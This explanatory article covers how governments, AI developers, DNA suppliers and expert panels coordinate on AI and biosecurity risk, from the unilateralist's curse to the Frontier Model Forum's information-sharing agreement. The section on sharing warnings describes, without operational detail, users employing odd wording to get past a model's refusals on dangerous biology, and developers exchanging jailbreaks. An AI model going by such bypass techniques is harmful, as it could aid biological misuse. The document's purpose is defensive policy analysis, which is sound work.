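# Multi-stakeholder coordination on AI risk and biosecurity: how the methods work and where they fail

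## Who must coordinate and why it is hard

Multi-stakeholder coordination on AI risk and biosecurity means that governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups try to act together against dangers that none of them can remove alone. The AI concerns are mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Biosecurity means measures to prevent the theft, misuse or deliberate release of harmful biological agents, and of the knowledge and tools to make them. Both fields deal with dual-use technology, meaning that the same model or laboratory method can serve beneficial and harmful ends. In both fields, harm easily crosses borders, but most legal authority is national.

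### The parties and what each controls

A stakeholder is a party that affects a risk, bears it or holds knowledge needed to manage it. In frontier AI, developers have the most direct control. They decide what to train, which tests to run before release, who gets access and which requests the model should refuse. A developer permanently gives up most of this control if it publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then run and alter the model. Cloud providers rent out the computing power used to train and run models. They know who rents it and how much, and they can cut a customer off, but they usually know little about what the customer is computing.

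Governments can legislate, fund research, restrict exports and draw on intelligence that companies lack, but they depend on those companies for technical knowledge. External evaluators, who test a company's models or safeguards from outside it, control little beyond their own findings and often need the developer's permission to test at all. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds civil society and the operators of critical infrastructure to the list, and points out that no party has authority over all the areas where a crisis would demand a response. It criticizes companies' safety policies for concentrating on prevention. If prevention failed, these parties would have some of their most important conversations for the first time during the emergency.

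Biology has a longer list of parties. DNA suppliers make DNA to order, so they can check the order and the customer before shipping. Laboratories control the biological agents and who may handle them. Funders decide which experiments get money and can attach safety conditions, but they have no control over work that others fund. Health agencies watch for outbreaks and organise the response, so they see early evidence that something has gone wrong but have little power to prevent it. Treaty states have joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but each must turn that legal duty into domestic law before it applies to any laboratory.

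The difficulty of coordination depends partly on how many parties are involved. Frontier models are built by a group of companies small enough for their heads to meet in one room, while biological work goes on in thousands of laboratories, many of which have never dealt with a security official.

### Where the two fields meet

The general models behind chatbots can explain published biology, help plan a project and suggest what to do when it fails. This helps students, but it might also help someone who wants to cause harm and lacks the training. A developer that runs its model as a service can refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts.

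Biological design tools are more specialised. Researchers train them on gene or protein data to propose new biological molecules with a desired property. University groups build many of these tools and often release them for anyone to download, so a safety policy that binds only the large AI companies does not cover those groups. A design is only a file until somebody makes the molecule. This often means ordering DNA, so DNA suppliers matter to AI safety even if they have never used a language model.

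As a result, information is scattered across organizations. An AI developer may notice a worrying conversation, a DNA supplier may notice an odd order, and a university may notice an employee working on something outside his project. Each has reasons to keep quiet, such as privacy law, commercial secrecy or fear of liability.

In February 2025 RAND, a US research institute, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, brought together experts in AI and biosecurity in Paris. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted both general and specialised AI tools to be tested against misuse scenarios, and wanted privacy-protecting ways for the two communities to share information. These requests show what invited experts from advanced industrial economies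 thought was missing, but they give no evidence on whether the proposed remedies work.

### Processes, networks and bodies

In a multi-stakeholder process, governments and non-government parties jointly discuss, draft or carry out a decision. There is no general rule for who counts as a stakeholder or who may speak for one. The conveners usually choose, which gives them a good deal of influence over the result.

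The other two terms describe standing arrangements. An informal network is a group that works without a treaty, usually with no legal force and little or no secretariat. A formal body is an organisation or meeting of parties set up by a treaty, law or United Nations resolution, with fixed membership and decision rules. Either may run a multi-stakeholder process, and either may consist of governments alone. Five features determine where an arrangement falls between the two.

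| Feature | Informal end | Formal end |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Members invite one another and may drift in or out | A founding text says who belongs and how to join |
| Decision rule | Members talk until they agree, or act separately | A written rule requires a vote or consensus |
| Legal force | Soft law, meaning written commitments that do not bind legally | Obligations in law |
| Staff | Members share the work, or one of them hosts | A permanent secretariat with its own budget |
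| Sanction | Embarrassment, or no invitation to the next meeting | Penalties, suspension or trade measures |

Real arrangements seldom fall at the same end of every row. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but has no inspectorate. An industry group with no legal standing might expel a member that breaks its code, which is a sanction if customers care about membership. An arrangement's formality is therefore a poor guide to its strength, and it helps to consider each feature separately.

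### Free riding and weakest links

Safety is partly a public good because it benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to produce it. A company that delays a release by three months for further tests loses revenue, while its competitors and the rest of the world share the benefit of the lower risk. Each party therefore has a reason to free ride, leaving the safety work to others, even if it means no harm. Mengesha argues that frontier AI has this structure, because the costs fall on those who slow development, narrow deployment or keep emergency capacity on standby. He adds that firms resist writing down in advance what they would do, because vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and rivals. He bases his case on theory and comparison with other industries, and does not measure the resulting shortfall in safety work.

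In a weakest-link problem, protection is only as good as the least careful participant's. If nine of ten DNA suppliers would refuse a dangerous order but the tenth would ship it, the refusals only delay the buyer. The same holds for AI models if a user refused by one model can turn to another with similar ability and weaker safeguards. Under ordinary free riding, every contribution still adds to the total, but here extra effort by the most careful participant achieves almost nothing. A method that suits a weakest-link problem must therefore reach the least careful participants, by helping them, compelling them or cutting them off from customers. A code that only conscientious participants sign can raise the average standard without much reducing the danger.

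### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits decides for all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the "unilateralist's curse". One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many others could have done the same, and only one person had to misjudge the harm for it to happen.

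In their model, *N* actors consider an initiative whose true value to everyone is *V*. Each sees *V* plus a random error, and each goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. Suppose *V* is in fact negative, and let *p* be the chance that any one actor wrongly judges it positive. The chance that a given actor holds back is 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance that all hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

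1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten actors each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful step safe, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one takes the step, even though none of them is selfish or biased. The group's average judgement may be excellent, but the most optimistic actor determines whether the step is taken.

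Independence does a lot of work in that figure. If all ten actors rely on the same flawed risk assessment, they err together, and the chance that at least one acts falls back to 5%. For a case in between, suppose that half of each actor's 5% comes from a mistake common to all and the rest is its own. The answer is then about 25%. (If the errors tend to exclude one another, so that at most one actor is ever wrong at a time, it rises to 50%.)

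Correlation lowers the risk of a lone mistake but also makes majority voting less effective. With independent errors, a majority vote among the ten would wrongly approve the step about three times in a million. With the half-shared errors, it would do so about 2.5% of the time, because when all ten make the same mistake, no one is left to outvote it. Bostrom and colleagues note that voting reduces systematic bias only to the extent that individual biases are independent. AI companies' biases are probably not very independent, since the companies use similar tests, hire from one another and face the same commercial pressure.

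The simplest remedy the paper offers is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This can fail if they don't know who else is able to act, if they still disagree after full discussion, or if the information itself is dangerous.

An actor can also correct for the curse on its own. At an auction, the winner is likely to be the bidder who most overestimated the value, so a sensible bidder offers less than its own estimate. Similarly, an actor should judge the initiative's value as if everyone else had already judged it a bad idea. In one worked case, where both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, the best rule is to proceed only if the estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. The paper that presents this case expresses doubt that people can carry out such calculations in practice.

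Their remaining proposal is that an actor keep its own opinion but defer in action, which can mean deferring to existing law, to a majority vote, or to its best guess of how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended work on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) until they could discuss the safety concerns together. The pause held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed guidelines in February 1975. But deferring to national law leaves the same problem between countries, because the country that judges the initiative most favourably is the most likely to permit it.

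Deciding who should vote is also difficult. If only those able to act may vote, enthusiasts are overrepresented, because people who thought a technology too dangerous never built the capacity for it. Extending the vote to everyone affected makes the group very hard to assemble.

A veto produces the same curse in reverse. Under a consensus rule, which adopts a text only if no participant objects, a single participant who wrongly judges a good text harmful can block it. If each of 190 states has an independent 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one blocks the text is about 85%. This figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, since actual vetoes often reflect national interest more than honest error, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, a group cannot escape the curse by requiring everyone's consent to everything.

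A serious objection to deferring to the group is that much progress began with people whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* raises this objection with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US record of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. The paper concedes that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity, and the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. The paper replies that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg, and that past societies may have suppressed dissent so heavily that the curse happened to push them back towards the right level of dissent.

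The last reply is a large concession, because it means the case for deference depends on how much a particular field already discourages independent action. The case seems strongest for irreversible steps, such as publishing a dangerous method, and weak for whistleblowing, where the group deciding is often the one with something to hide.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Free riding might be manageable if everyone knew exactly how much effort would avert a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, each member lost €15. An equal share of that total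 was 15 chips, which cost €6. Before buying, players made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions.

Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. With a known threshold and a known loss, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe, and in both failures one player fell far short of a pledge. All ten groups succeeded when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, but none did when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. With the uncertain threshold, players' average proposal rose from about 152 chips to 166, while average purchases fell from 151 to 77. Results were similarly poor when both the loss and the threshold were uncertain.

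Within an uncertain range *W* chips wide, each additional chip cuts the chance of disaster by 1/*W*. For a player who stands to lose €15, that is worth 15/*W* euros, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. With a range of 100 chips, an expensive chip costs €1 but returns only €0.20 to the buyer, so the buyer loses money even though the group gains €2. Buying one is worthwhile for the player only if 15/*W* + 0.05 is at least 1, which means *W* can be no more than about 15.8 chips. If the range is narrower than that, players need only trust one another to contribute, but if it is wider, each does better by holding back even when all the others contribute.

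In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then looked for this dividing line, using ten groups for each range.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
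| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escape. The figures in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment and probably come from the same groups, so the two samples should not be added together.

A later experiment found a weaker effect. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a game that 240 people in Australia played in groups of six. It ran for ten rounds, so players could react to what others had paid. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90% with a known threshold and 42% with an uncertain one. In some groups, the experimenters narrowed the range halfway through the game to within 10% of the expected threshold. Those groups' average chance was 61%, but with ten groups per version, the improvement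 was not statistically significant.

Mengesha applies the finding to AI, writing that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. The 2012 experiment contradicts the claim about consequences, since all ten groups that did not know the size of the loss succeeded. The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty suggests that parties can disagree about how bad an AI or biological disaster would be and still cooperate, provided they agree on what would cause it.

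How far results from a game played for a few euros apply to companies and states is a matter of judgement. The players were equals, whereas companies and states differ enormously in power. The players also knew that a threshold existed and what the odds were, but nobody can be sure that AI risk has a single threshold, and the real odds are unknown. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* describes mixed findings on whether groups do even worse when they do not know the odds. A developer may also earn a great deal by pressing on, which no player could. Because the game adds contributions together, it has little bearing on weakest-link problems. The direction of the effect probably does carry over, since uncertainty about where the danger point lies gives each party a reason to promise generously and deliver less.

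Better science could narrow the range, but in these games the range had to become very narrow before behaviour changed much. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend changing the payoffs directly. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. This made staying out cost more than joining, as long as enough other countries joined.

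## Expert panels that agree on the facts

The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperated well only when they knew where the danger began. An expert panel tries to supply that kind of knowledge. It brings together people who disagree, has them look at the same evidence and publishes what they can all endorse. Governments and companies can then debate what to do without first having to settle the facts.

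### From disagreement to a usable text

The convener starts by choosing the members, and a view that none of them holds is unlikely to reach the final text. Members or their staff collect the relevant studies, and a smaller group drafts a summary. Outside specialists, and often governments, comment on the draft. The writers accept some comments and reject others, and whoever has final authority over the text settles any remaining disagreements. Some panels let members who still object record their dissent.

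Much depends on who has the final say on a report's wording. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations (UN) body that assesses climate science, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments find it hard to disown sentences they have approved, but any of them can hold out for weaker wording. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford proposal for a UN panel on AI, suggested voting instead. An advisory council could change the wording by a two-thirds majority on each amendment and, if consensus failed, approve the report by the same margin. No single government could then block a sentence, but a report could be published despite objections from almost a third of the council.

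### The Delphi method

In discussions, people defer to whoever is senior, confident or loud. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Each expert gives an estimate privately. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the experts may then revise their estimates. The coordinator repeats this until the answers stop changing much.

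Suppose that five experts estimate what percentage of a country's laboratories would fail a surprise safety inspection.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 11.6 |
| Round 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 7 |

The gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 39 percentage points to 12. Suppose that inspectors then visit every laboratory and 20% fail. Only the first round's range included the right answer. The median was 15 points too low in both rounds, and the mean moved further from 20%. The average expert's error fell from 16.4 points to 13, but mostly because Expert E came down from 40%. Anyone who saw only the second round would have thought 20% very unlikely.

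Experts may move towards the middle because they have heard a good argument or because they dislike being the outlier, and the numbers look the same either way. Anonymity removes the pressure to defer to rank, but experts may still feel pressure to move towards the median. Like a majority vote, feedback can't correct a mistake that everyone has taken from the same source. A careful Delphi study therefore publishes the spread of both the first and final estimates, and the reasons experts gave for changing theirs. Where possible, it also tests the experts on questions whose answers are known.

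### Two international panels on AI

Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The UK government published the first report as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The rules for that report let the chair choose the writers and decide the final wording. Governments nominated an advisory panel to comment on drafts. If its members could not agree, the chair decided, and those who still objected could ask for a footnote or appendix giving their view.

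The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the same division of power. A writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the content, and the advisory panel gave only technical feedback. Civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also reviewed the draft. According to the abstract, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one adviser. The report's list of those nations includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers and reviewers work at American institutions.

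The UN panel has a more formal basis. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

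The General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote in August 2025, but the choice of members was contentious. Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) that the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States' European allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

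The panel published its first findings less than five months later, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Governments could not edit the report. The panel's members claim a "broad consensus" but add that nobody is expected to endorse every point.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | Chair picks the writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | Secretary-General recommends 40 members; General Assembly appoints them |
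| Who controls the text | Chair and writing team | The panel's members |
| Published so far | Interim report in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, shorter updates between them | Preliminary report in July 2026 |
| Biological misuse | A full section | A short entry in a list of evidence gaps |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The two bodies are less independent of each other than the table suggests. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, which the UN panel cites repeatedly. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

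On biological misuse, Bengio and colleagues report strong test results but much weaker evidence about the real world. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Earlier trials that compared people with and without AI assistance had found little or no effect, but their samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. A later trial reported by Anthropic found that a model with its safeguards off helped substantially with stand-in tasks. National security law and weapons treaties restrict more realistic experiments, so Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the danger.

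For specialised biological design tools, they cite a survey which found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards at all.

The UN panel's members agree that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but they write that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Because the General Assembly confined the panel to non-military matters, its members treat the military aspects of biological misuse as outside their remit. The Safety Report is a better source for a government that wants a detailed account of the biological evidence. The UN panel had to cover far more subjects, from farming to children's rights, and the General Assembly asked for expertise in AI and related fields rather than in biosecurity.

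### Asilomar and the power of funders

Neither AI panel sets limits on research. The best-known case of scientists setting such limits is the pause in recombinant DNA work, which began in July 1974 with a letter from eleven American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, including some that would give bacteria new toxin genes or antibiotic resistance. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of such work, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

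About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, from the United States and about a dozen other countries, along with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. Participants disagreed sharply about how dangerous the work was, and nobody had the data to settle the matter. The organisers therefore asked what precautions would be sensible given the uncertainty. They drafted a statement overnight, and participants approved it on the last morning with few objections.

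The statement replaced the pause with graded precautions. Researchers would estimate each experiment's risk and match the containment to it, using physical barriers such as sealed cabinets and biological ones such as weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few kinds of experiment would still have to wait.

The agreement had no legal force, but the NIH turned its principles into guidelines in June 1976. Scientists who took NIH money had to follow them or risk losing it, and their institutions had to set up committees to review the work. The guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

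Laboratory technicians, environmental groups and people who lived near the laboratories had no real part in the meeting, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. Some of these omissions caused trouble later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of residents to review it. The residents let the work go ahead with extra conditions.

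Asilomar, often cited as proof that scientists can govern themselves, shows that a small field can stop, agree on rules and start again within a year. It is weaker evidence that the rules prevented harm. No known disaster followed, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years as experience suggested the danger was smaller than feared. Either good precautions or a low initial risk would produce that record.

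### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while DNA and RNA use right-handed ones. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

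In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They warned that immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop a mirror bacterium because they recognise microbes largely by molecular shape. If it spread, it could infect people, animals and plants, and might be impossible to recall. They thought such an organism was at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody try to create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such attempts. They did not ask for a halt to work on individual mirror molecules.

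People who sign a warning already agree with it, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than agreement among a panel chosen to represent different views. But several of the authors had worked towards mirror cells, and Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her research on them. This makes the warning hard to explain as professional self-interest.

The discussion continued in 2025 at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in February, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and at the University of Manchester in September. Participants broadly accepted that nobody should build a mirror organism as things stand. They found it harder to agree on where research leading towards one should stop. The main dispute is over mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Mirror ribosomes could make drugs but would also be a step towards a mirror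 organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life, but neither its advice nor the scientists' statements bind any laboratory.

Mirror organisms are a favourable case for an expert panel because the question arose early. No company earns money from them and few laboratories could work towards one, so a halt means giving up little. AI developers, by contrast, were already competing fiercely for customers when governments convened their first panel on AI.

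### Workshops and forums on AI and biology

Most expert groups on AI and biology are much smaller than the UN panel and meet for a few hours or days. The workshop that RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held in Paris in February 2025 had about 25 participants from government, industry and research institutions. According to Attal-Juncqua and colleagues, participants answered questionnaires beforehand, similar to the first round of a Delphi study, and then met for three sessions on risk thresholds, research priorities and collaboration. Participants strongly favoured "if–then" rules, in which a measurable sign of danger triggers a response fixed in advance. They proposed eight actions, including "coalitions of the willing", common safety standards, safe testing environments and better coordination between government agencies.

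In their summary of the proceedings, published seven months later, Attal-Juncqua and colleagues name no government or company that has adopted any of the eight proposals. Some AI companies already had if–then rules in their safety policies before the workshop, so wider use of such rules afterward would not show that the workshop had any influence. The proposals are also broad. Almost anyone could support better coordination, and unless someone is made responsible for it by a set date, there is no way to identify who has failed to act.

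NTI's AIxBio Global Forum, originally the International AI-Bio Forum, is an attempt to keep such a group together. More than 25 people joined its first online meeting in April 2024. NTI lists participants from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and international institutions, as well as experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants wanted countries without advanced AI to take part because those countries would face the risks too.

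Two working groups with more than 50 experts between them met that autumn, and Teran (2024) describes their recommendations in an article for NTI. The group on biological design tools discussed attaching metadata to a tool's designs so that a DNA supplier could learn something about the user's intent. It also pointed out that comparing a sequence with known pathogens is not enough, because future screening will have to consider a protein's structure and likely function. The other group asked for regular reviews of new technology and for standard tests of AI models, run by outside evaluators.

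Two of these ideas led to further work. A project to develop the metadata standards was already under way in 2024, and NTI, which convened the experts, followed their advice itself and now publishes a review of new developments, the *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, with an edition in spring 2026. Both results are modest, but they are more than there is to show for the Paris workshop, probably because a standing forum has staff who can take up a proposal after the meeting ends.

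### Speed, consensus and authority

Annual reports are slow compared with the pace of AI development. The UN panel's members cite a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual editions. The virology result in the February 2026 Safety Report concerned a model that OpenAI had released ten months earlier.

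Both bodies try to keep up by publishing between their main reports. The second "Key Update" of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), on managing risk, came out in November 2025, three months before the full edition. The UN panel plans short briefs on pressing issues and, according to the United Nations (2026), its first comprehensive report in 2027. Faster publishing has limited benefit because the research itself is slow. A trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory takes months, and by then companies may have replaced the model it tested. Some findings last longer, such as the finding that releasing model weights is permanent.

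False consensus is a subtler problem. A sentence in the UN panel's report might have the enthusiastic support of all 40 members or the grudging acceptance of 25, and readers cannot tell which. Vague wording can also hide a split. The best answer is to describe the disagreement, as Bengio and colleagues do when they discuss whether humans could lose control of AI. They write that some experts find this implausible and others think it likely enough to deserve attention, and they trace the split to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will use them. This is more useful to a government than an average of expert opinion, because the government then knows what evidence would change the answer. Footnotes recording dissent would also help, although members who want to be invited back may hesitate to use them.

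Critics can also attack the choice of members. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places. A US diplomat complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members and said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The open call and the disclosure rules address part of the complaint, but the UN would strengthen its case by publishing why it chose some qualified applicants over others.

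Any membership rule also has drawbacks. The limit of two members per nationality gives the United States and China at most four seats between them, although companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. This makes the panel more credible to the rest of the world but leaves it with fewer people who know those companies from the inside. Adding company scientists would bring in that knowledge but also conflicts of interest. The UN panel's members note that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. No membership rule can fix that, but joint testing of models by governments might.

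Finally, nobody has to act on a panel's findings. Both AI panels refuse even to recommend policies, so that the scientists keep control of what the reports say. If a sentence in a report automatically triggered a regulation, governments would fight over its wording. States that want a scientific body for the Biological Weapons Convention face the same tension between independence and influence.

A panel's non-binding finding can still matter if someone with power over the research adopts it, as the NIH did after Asilomar. But the largest frontier AI developers fund their research with their own revenue and investors' money, so no public agency can change their behaviour by attaching conditions to a grant.

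## Sharing warnings and handling incidents together

Information sharing passes what one party has noticed to others who can act on it, often before anyone is sure what it means. It is needed for information that loses its value within days, since an expert panel may take a year to agree on a text. For example, a company that finds a new way around its model's safeguards needs to tell a few people quickly, because someone may already be trying the same method on its rivals' models.

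### How a warning travels

Suppose an AI developer notices several accounts using the same odd wording to get past its model's refusals on dangerous biology. Its staff first have to recognise this as a threat rather than a student's clumsy question. Lawyers and security staff then decide whether the company may share the wording itself, the account details or only the fact that the trick exists. The company passes this on to a limited group, such as the security teams at other developers. They try the wording on their own models, fix any weakness and report what they found.

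A failure at any step wastes the work done in the others. The last step is easy to overlook, but a security team that receives fifty unranked alerts a day may well ignore the one that matters.

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the largest American developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, and the law usually requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering, and an authority that is good at receiving reports may have nobody able to do that work.

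The Forum also asks governments not to let participation in a sharing group trigger a duty to report, because companies would share less with one another if it did. The point is fair, but it also serves the Forum's members, who might prefer to keep some incidents among themselves. A law could base the duty on the incident itself, so that telling a rival about a near miss would neither create a duty to tell the regulator nor remove one.

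### What keeps companies quiet

AI companies mention competition law more than any other barrier. It forbids rivals to fix prices or agree to limit output, and a court may treat an exchange of plans as evidence of such a deal. A warning about an attack carries little of this risk. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause concern. A joint decision to delay new models is far closer to what the law forbids. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a developer's warning that its unreleased model has shown a dangerous ability, because the warning also gives rivals information about the product.

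Trade secrets cause a similar problem, because a useful description of a weakness may reveal how a safeguard works. Liability discourages written warnings in particular, since a victim's lawyers can use them to prove what the company knew and when.

Sometimes the information in a warning is itself dangerous. A full account of how someone extracted harmful instructions from a model would help others do the same. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, by the same formula as the unilateralist's curse. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients and 45% with sixty. Yet in a weakest-link problem, the sixtieth recipient may be the one who most needs the warning. Sending different versions to different people eases this conflict. A DNA supplier needs to know which customer or order to check, but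 doesn't need to see the conversation that raised the suspicion.

Membership agreements and handling labels lower these barriers. A membership agreement settles in advance what members may share and what recipients may do with it, so lawyers don't have to negotiate each case. A handling label shows how widely a recipient may share a particular item. Security teams commonly use the five labels of the Traffic Light Protocol.

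| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber + Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own. If a member ignores them, the group's main sanction is to stop sharing information with that member.

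The third device is a trusted intermediary, which collects reports and removes what would identify or embarrass the sender. American pilots have reported their mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names before it circulates the lessons, and it has no power to punish pilots. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The scheme works because the regulator gave up some of its power to punish, which would be harder to do for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

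### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It took until March 2025 for all six to sign an information-sharing agreement. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members' experts and lawyers had spent the preceding year defining its scope and legal protections. Meanwhile, the Forum tried a simpler approach. It helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic was about to publish several ways of defeating safeguards, and when OpenAI published reports on misuse.

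Under the voluntary agreement, members may share three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. The third is "capabilities of concern", which include abilities related to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks and a model's ability to act on its own. The Frontier Model Forum says recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards, test models or prepare for incidents.

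Biosecurity has been part of this from the start. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) describes using shared information to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions in biology and cybersecurity, and to produce data for testing them. The Forum planned to say more about these resources later, and it keeps some materials private because publishing them would create a risk. Its public work includes *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a July brief on what happens when a general AI agent can operate specialised biological software. The combination may have abilities that neither shows when evaluators test it alone. The subject suits the Forum because the agent's developer and the biological tool's maker each see only half of the system.

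All the evidence that the sharing works comes from the Forum. Its *Progress Update* reports that members successfully exchanged all three kinds of information and that this supported their safety work, but it gives no numbers. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the content of warnings, but not to withhold how many warnings members sent, how long they took to send them and how many led to a repair. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether members share information often or only occasionally.

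The other limit is membership, since the Forum's six members include neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, but that would still leave out the university groups that build biological design tools.

### Copying, cartels and commercial interest

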